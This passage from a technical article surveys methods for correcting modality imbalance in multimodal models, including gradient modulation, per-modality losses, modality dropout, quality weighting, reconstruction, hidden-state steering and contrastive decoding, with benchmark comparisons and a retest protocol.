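Suppose the text alone gives the correct class an average probability of 0.8 and the audio alone gives it 0.4. Then $\rho_t = 2$, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the text's coefficient is $1 - \tanh(1) \approx 0.24$. If a text weight has a gradient of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.001, its step shrinks from 0.0005 to about 0.00012 before the noise is added. The audio encoder takes its full step. The text's coefficient drops abruptly from 1 to 0.54 as soon as the text's average probability slightly exceeds the audio's.

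Multiplying a gradient by 0.24 also cuts the variance of its random fluctuations to about 6% of the original. The added noise compensates for this reduction, because such fluctuations often help a network generalise to new data.

OGM-GE raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.9% on CREMA-D and from 49.1% to 50.6% on VGGSound. Most of these gains may have little to do with balance, because the noise alone did almost as well on CREMA-D, as noted earlier, and reached 50.3% on VGGSound. The method needs no extra networks, but *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024), a later account of it, notes that it slows training overall. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the encoders in the joint network still did not outperform the best single-modality network.

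### Giving each encoder its own loss

A more direct remedy is to add a classifier for each modality, so that the audio encoder has an error that the text cannot reduce. Gradient-Blend, which Wang, Tran and Feiszli introduced in their 2019 work on overfitting, trains on a weighted sum of the joint loss and the single-modality losses. To set the weights, it first trains each classifier for a while and measures two things: $G_k$, the fall in loss on held-out data, and $O_k$, the growth of the gap between held-out and training loss. The weight of classifier $k$ is proportional to

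$$\frac{G_k}{O_k^2},$$

so a classifier that mostly memorises its examples counts for little. Suppose the text classifier's held-out loss falls by 0.4 while its gap grows by 0.4, and the audio classifier's loss falls by 0.2 while its gap grows by 0.1. Their scores are 2.5 and 20, so the audio loss gets eight times the weight, although the text classifier has improved more. The price is the extra classifiers and the additional runs that measure $G_k$ and $O_k$.

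Even a plain sum of the losses can help a lot. In *Adaptive Redundancy Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Refinement* (2025), adding single-modality losses raised the joint network's accuracy on CREMA-D from 66.5% to 70.7%. The weaker branch's accuracy rose from 38.9% to 57.3%, while the stronger branch's stayed at 58.3%. *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition* (2025) also found notable gains for every tested method that used such losses.

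One can also train the models separately and combine their answers, as *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) considers. This prevents any encoder from weakening another's training signal. But averaging the models' scores cannot represent a rule such as "praise in an ironic tone is criticism", so this works poorly when much of the information is synergistic.

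### Hiding the stronger modality during training

Modality dropout removes whole modalities from randomly chosen training examples. *BALM* (2026), a framework for data in which some modalities are missing more often than others, writes the damaged input as

$$\tilde{x}_i^m = \begin{cases} x_i^m & \text{with probability } 1 - r_m, \\ 0 & \text{with probability } r_m, \end{cases}$$

and keeps at least one modality in every example. Each modality has its own rate $r_m$, so a developer can remove the text more often than the sound.

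The earlier gradient example shows why dropout could help. Once the network had learned that "loved" indicates a positive clip, the error reaching the audio encoder was 0.05, although the audio encoder alone would have had an error of 0.5. If 20% of such clips lose their text, the average error becomes $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.14$, almost three times as large. Dropout adds almost no computation, but the text encoder trains on a fifth fewer examples, and too high a dropout rate can leave the stronger encoder undertrained.

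In Peng and colleagues' comparison, randomly dropping the sound during training raised accuracy on CREMA-D from 51.7% to 54.4%, and dropping the images raised it to 53.3%. On Kinetics-Sounds, where sound is the stronger modality, dropping the images raised accuracy from 59.8% to 61.3%, while dropping the sound raised it only to 60.3%. If dropout worked only by restoring balance between the modalities, dropping the sound should have helped more, so part of the benefit is probably that random masking generally protects against overfitting.

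Other methods remove data less randomly. On-the-fly prediction modulation (OPM) drops features of the stronger modality with a probability that changes during training. *Rebalanced Multimodal Learning with Data-aware Unimodal Sampling* (2025) changes how many examples each encoder receives. Giving the sound encoder 32 examples per step and the video encoder 64, instead of equal numbers, narrowed the gap between them and improved the combined result.

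### How the rebalancing methods compare

*BalanceBenchmark* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It tested 17 methods on seven datasets, with the same encoders and training schedule for every method on a given dataset. The table gives accuracy for some of these methods. MMPareto combines the gradients of the joint and single-modality losses into an update that reduces all of them, and modality valuation resamples examples according to how much each modality contributes.

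| Training | CREMA-D | Kinetics-Sounds | Food-101 | CMU-MOSEI | VGGSound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single modality | 59.4% | 55.1% | 86.2% | 80.6% | 41.3% |
| Ordinary joint training | 65.5% | 65.6% | 91.7% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| OGM | 67.8% | 67.0% | 91.8% | 80.5% | 48.3% |
| Gradient-Blend | 71.6% | 68.8% | 92.6% | 79.6% | 51.4% |
| OPM | 68.8% | 66.9% | 93.1% | 80.0% | 49.1% |
| Modality valuation | 75.9% | 68.0% | 92.2% | 79.8% | 48.3% |
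| MMPareto | 80.0% | 74.6% | 92.8% | 81.2% | 49.4% |

Gradient modulation (OGM) gained only 2.3 points on CREMA-D in this benchmark. In its original 2022 test it gained 7.3, even without the added noise. Joint training now scores 65.5% instead of 51.7%, so the original gain may have depended on a weak baseline. Gradient-Blend, the oldest method in the table, beat OGM on four of the five datasets. The benchmark is not independent, because Di Hu, one of its authors, also worked on OGM, OPM, modality valuation and MMPareto.

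On the sentiment analysis dataset CMU-MOSEI, training on text alone beat ordinary joint training, and only three of the 17 methods beat text alone, by at most 0.6 points. The networks trained on only voice or only face scored 71.1% and 71.0%, with F1 scores of 41.7. A model that always gave the same answer would score almost exactly the same, so these encoders had apparently learned nothing useful even without competition from text. Better features or more data would probably help them more than rebalancing would.

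Xu and colleagues also varied the strength of the methods and measured imbalance as the difference between the modalities' Shapley values. Reducing a large imbalance improved accuracy up to a point. Reducing it further lowered accuracy, sometimes below that of ordinary joint training, because the network undervalued the more informative modality. The strength should therefore be chosen by validation accuracy, including accuracy on damaged inputs, rather than by how equal the modalities' contributions are.

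Methods that change the features or the fusion step needed the least computation on average ($6.9 \times 10^{13}$ operations), followed by those that change the loss ($8.4 \times 10^{13}$), the data ($11.4 \times 10^{13}$) and the optimisation ($16.9 \times 10^{13}$). The optimisation group includes methods that reset or alternate the training of encoders, so its average is a poor guide to how much computation simple gradient scaling needs.

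Papers on newer methods report larger gains, but seldom compare against the same methods. *AIM* (2025), which adjusts training within each encoder, raised accuracy on CREMA-D by 13.9% over joint training and by 1.6% over MLA, the best of the methods it was compared with. In the benchmark, though, MMPareto scored almost 8 points above MLA on the same dataset. *MILES* (2025) uses the conditional utilization rates described earlier to set a separate learning rate for each modality, and reports encoders about as accurate as those of single-modality models.

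### Weighting inputs by their quality

Even a well-trained encoder can mislead the fusion step when its input is damaged. QA-MoE, the model by Zhu and colleagues that scored well without text in the previous section, therefore estimates the quality of each modality. Its encoder produces a mean vector $\mu_m$ and a variance for each coordinate of that vector. If $v_m$ is the average of these variances, the quality is

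$$r_m = \frac{1}{1 + v_m}.$$

An average variance of 0.25 gives a quality of 0.8, and an average variance of 4 gives 0.2. Eight small networks, called experts, process the mean vector, with three active at a time. The model then mixes their output $E(\mu_m)$ with a learned default vector:

$$y_m = r_m\,E(\mu_m) + (1 - r_m)\,y_{\text{default}}.$$

The inputs have no quality labels, so the model also predicts the uncertainty of its sentiment score $\hat{y}$, as a log-variance $s$. Training minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-s}(y - \hat{y})^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}s$, which is lowest when $e^s$ equals the squared error. Random noise and missing modalities produce large errors during training, which Zhu and colleagues expect to raise the predicted variance for damaged inputs.

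The table compares QA-MoE's accuracy with that of MoMKE, the strongest of the competitors on average.

| Missing input | QA-MoE, MOSI | MoMKE, MOSI | QA-MoE, MOSEI | MoMKE, MOSEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.9% | 87.1% |
| Voice | 88.1% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Face | 88.5% | 87.2% | 87.8% | 86.7% |
| Voice and face | 87.2% | 86.6% | 87.6% | 86.5% |
| Text | 65.7% | 64.0% | 73.2% | 73.3% |

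The published averages exaggerate QA-MoE's lead over MoMKE. On CMU-MOSI, QA-MoE averages 78.0% and MoMKE 75.2%, but only QA-MoE's average includes the score on intact inputs. Over the six incomplete combinations alone, QA-MoE leads by 0.7 points on CMU-MOSI and 0.8 on CMU-MOSEI.

Accuracy on CMU-MOSI fell only from 89.4% to 87.7% as noise rose from the lowest to the highest level tested. This kind of weighting is unlikely to help with a well-formed but false transcript. Such a transcript doesn't look noisy, so the model would rate its quality as high and rely on it.

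### Reconstructing missing words

The amount of missing text is a poor guide to how much meaning remains. Choi, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis with Incomplete Modalities via Semantic-aware Completeness based Reconstruction*, give the example "Kids are gonna love the film". If only "love the" survives, two thirds of the words are gone but the sentiment is still clear. Their model, TCMR, estimates what remains in four steps:

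1. Train a text classifier on complete transcripts to predict whether a clip is positive, neutral or negative.
2. Mask random words and record the probability that this classifier still gives the correct class. That probability is the transcript's completeness.
3. Train a small network to estimate the completeness, $\hat{w}$, from the damaged transcript alone, since the correct class is unknown in use.
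4. Predict substitute text features $\bar{H}_t$ from the voice and face, and mix them with the damaged text's features $H_t$:

$$\hat{H}_t = \hat{w}\,H_t + (1 - \hat{w})\,\bar{H}_t.$$

The completeness is 0.86 for "love the". It is 0.10 for "I really dig this movie" with "really dig" and "movie" masked, although 40% of the words remain.

Choi and colleagues tested missing rates from 0% to 90% in all three modalities and averaged the results over three seeds. On CMU-MOSI, TCMR classified clips as positive or negative with 72.0% accuracy, compared with 70.0% for LNLN, whose fusion module TCMR uses. TCMR's mean absolute error was 1.072, compared with 1.145 for LNLN. The error was 1.106 when TCMR used the share of surviving words as its completeness score, so the new score accounts for roughly half of the improvement. On CMU-MOSEI, TCMR's gain over LNLN was only 0.2 points, and another model,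 P-RMF, was slightly more accurate than TCMR. Training TCMR took 12.5 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 15.4 for LNLN.

Because the test damages all three modalities at once, its averages do not show how well voice and face replace the words. When Choi and colleagues used the true completeness values instead of the estimated ones, the error on CMU-MOSI dropped to 0.931. They treat this result as an upper bound on the method's performance. But the true values depend on the correct class, so some of the improvement may come from giving the model information about the answer.

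Reconstruction also cannot recover information that was unique to the text, and a plausible substitute could hide the fact that the words are gone.

### Steering a language model's hidden states

When a multimodal language model recognises the image but follows the text, a developer can try to change that preference without retraining the model. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) do this in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, using MC², the set of 2,000 image-text conflicts mentioned earlier. For each photograph, a language model wrote a short text that supports a different answer, and three annotators checked the conflict. The models averaged over 95% accuracy when given only the image or only the text. Each conflict question appears twice, with the options swapped, and an answer counts only if the model gives it both times.

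Zhang and colleagues measure preference by the Vision Ratio,

$$\frac{S_{\text{vision}}}{S_{\text{vision}} + S_{\text{text}}},$$

where the two scores are the shares of questions on which the model follows the image and the text. The ratio was 13.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 78.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

To find a direction for steering, they ran each question twice, once with an instruction to use the image and once with an instruction to use the text. Let $x_i^v$ and $x_i^t$ be the hidden states at the last token of the input in a chosen layer. The average difference over $N$ questions is

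$$u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i^t - x_i^v\right),$$

and the steering vector is

$$s = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert x_i^t \rVert}{\lVert u \rVert}\right)u .$$

Adding $s$ to the hidden states of that layer at every decoding step moves the model towards the text, and subtracting it moves the model towards the image. The intervention is strong because $s$ is scaled to the length of a typical hidden state. If $s$ were at right angles to a state of that length, adding it would turn the state by 45 degrees.

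| Model and direction | Unchanged | Instruction only | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, towards the image | 15.3% | 32.3% | 48.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, towards the image | 37.5% | 52.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, towards the text | 35.4% | 37.7% | 63.6% |
| InternVL3-8B, towards the text | 20.9% | 31.6% | 42.8% |

Each figure is the percentage of all questions on which the model followed the intended source. Another table in the same study lists LLaVA-OneVision-7B's starting value as 20.9%, so its gain is uncertain. MC² marks neither source as wrong, so the figures measure how well the model's preference can be controlled, not its accuracy.

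Accuracy improved less. On a part of the PhD benchmark that adds misleading text to questions about images, steering towards the image raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy from 6.0% to 18.4%. Accuracy rose most on questions about objects, from 8.0% to 51.5%. It stayed at 10.0% on questions about attributes and fell from 6.0% to 5.0% on counting. A single steering direction for all inputs evidently does not suit every kind of question.

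Steering too hard destroys the model's language. LLaVA-OneVision-7B followed the intended source in 57.1% of cases at the standard strength, 32.6% at one and a half times that strength, and 3.9% at twice. Qwen2.5-VL-7B tolerated stronger steering, peaking at 76.0% at one and a half times the standard strength and falling to 45.8% at twice. The method failed on LLaVA-1.5-7B because that model hardly responds to instructions about which source to use, so the two runs do not yield a meaningful direction. Once the vector had been calculated, steering added almost no time, with a question taking 2.00 seconds with it and 1.99 without.

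The developer still has to know which source to favour. Zhang and colleagues tried to automate this choice on a version of MC² in which they had degraded either the image or the text. For each question, they removed each source in turn and treated the one whose removal lowered the answer's probability more as the reliable one. This method identified the reliable source 85.3% of the time, and steering towards the source it chose raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 49.1% to 58.2%, compared with 62.7% when the reliable source was known. However, the method finds the source with more influence, which may not be the reliable one. If a model is following a fluent but false caption, removing the caption will probably lower the answer's probability more, and steering towards the caption would then make the error worse.

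### Preference training

Training can change a preference more permanently. In preference training, each example contains an answer that the image supports, $y^+$, and one that only the false text supports, $y^-$. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used form, minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

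where $x$ is the whole input, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how closely the model stays to the original. The bracket starts at zero. If the image's answer rises from a probability of 0.2 to 0.4 and the text's answer falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the bracket grows to $\ln 2 + \ln 1.4 \approx 1.03$ and the loss falls.

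The loss falls by the same amount whether the model uses the image or just learns to reject captions. To keep that shortcut from working, the training set also needs examples in which the caption is right and the rejected answer contradicts it. It should pair the same caption with different images too, so that the correct answer changes while the text stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train three models against their original preferences, varying the share of training examples in which image and text conflicted. The Vision Ratio shifted more with a larger share of conflicts, and more in Qwen2.5-VL-7B than in the 3B version. Fine-tuning can thus move preferences in either direction, so it can also overshoot. For example, the fine-tuning on false sound descriptions described earlier lowered accuracy when the descriptions were true.

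### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding leaves the weights alone and compares two runs at each token. One run has the full input, and the other has a missing or distorted image. If $z$ and $z'$ are their output scores, the model chooses its next token from

$$z + \alpha\,(z - z').$$

Suppose the full run scores the text's answer at 2.0 and the image's answer at 1.5, while the run without the image scores them at 2.5 and 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$, the new scores are 1.5 and 2.5, so the image's answer now scores higher. Including the image had already shifted the scores toward the image's answer, and the method doubles that shift.

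Doubling the image's effect on each token's score also amplifies errors when the model misreads the image. It can also promote absurd tokens. A token that scores −6 with the image and −10 without it rises to −2, although it was a poor choice in both runs. A common safeguard is to consider only tokens that were reasonably likely in the run with the image. The second run, without the image, roughly doubles the computation for each token.

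Removing the image shows how much it contributes, but when false text conflicts with the image, it is more useful to know what the model would answer without that text. This may be why GACL, which leaves out the text instead, did better on audio than contrastive methods.

### How a repair can look better than it is

Many studies train and test on the same kind of damage. Choi and colleagues use random word masks and zeros in both training and testing. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, the share of missing inputs is the same in training, validation and testing. Good results on such tests show that a model can learn to handle a known fault, but the signal from a failing microphone may not resemble random gaps.

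To separate the effect of QA-MoE's design from that of its training on damaged inputs, Zhu and colleagues also trained two competitors on damaged inputs and tested all three models on mixed damage. QA-MoE trained only on clean data had higher seven-class accuracy than the better retrained competitor (53.6% vs. 52.5%) but lower binary accuracy (87.3% vs. 89.6%). The other competitor's scores before retraining are identical to its scores on intact inputs in another table, so they may not come from the damaged test.

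A repair can also lower accuracy on clean inputs. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, two of the methods scored below ordinary joint training on CMU-MOSEI, and two others did so on VGGSound. A developer who reports only that accuracy drops less when inputs are damaged would miss this, because accuracy that starts lower has less room to fall.

A repair may replace one dominant modality with another. Suppose the text and image conflict in 200 examples, and the text is right in 100 of them and the image in the other 100. A model that follows the text 90% of the time answers 90 of the first group and 10 of the second correctly. If a repair makes it follow the image 90% of the time, it answers 10 of the first group and 90 of the second correctly. On a test with only false text, accuracy would rise from 10% to 90%, although the model still gets half of all the conflicts wrong.

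### A retest protocol

The original and the repaired model should take the same tests, on examples that played no part in choosing the repair or its settings.

1. Score both models on intact inputs. For a language model, include ordinary questions without conflicts and read some of the answers, since steering can damage fluency before it affects a multiple-choice score.
2. Remove each modality in turn from the whole test set, and then each pair if there are three. Compare the results with a constant answer and with a model trained on the remaining inputs alone. Test the weaker modalities too, because the repaired model may now depend on one of them.
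3. Apply damage that the training did not include. If the model trained on zeros and random masks, use real speech-recognition errors, long gaps or blurred video, at several levels of severity.
4. Test conflicts in both directions, with the text right in half of them and the other modality right in the rest. Report the two halves separately, and add cases in which the sources agree, to detect a model that has learned to reject one of them.
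5. For a language model, ask questions with the image or recording left out and no mention that it is missing. Count how often the model reports the problem and how often it invents an answer. Include intact inputs as well, since a model that always declines would pass.
6. Repeat everything over several seeds. For a classifier, this means training both versions again from different starting weights. For steering or prompts, vary the examples used to find the direction and the order of the options.

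Repeating the comparison over several seeds can change the conclusion. Suppose a repair changes accuracy without text by +4, +1, +3, −1 and +3 points over five paired seeds. The first pair alone would suggest a gain of 4 points. The average gain over all five is 2 points, with a standard error of about 0.9. With so few runs, the 95% interval extends from −0.5 to 4.5, which includes zero.
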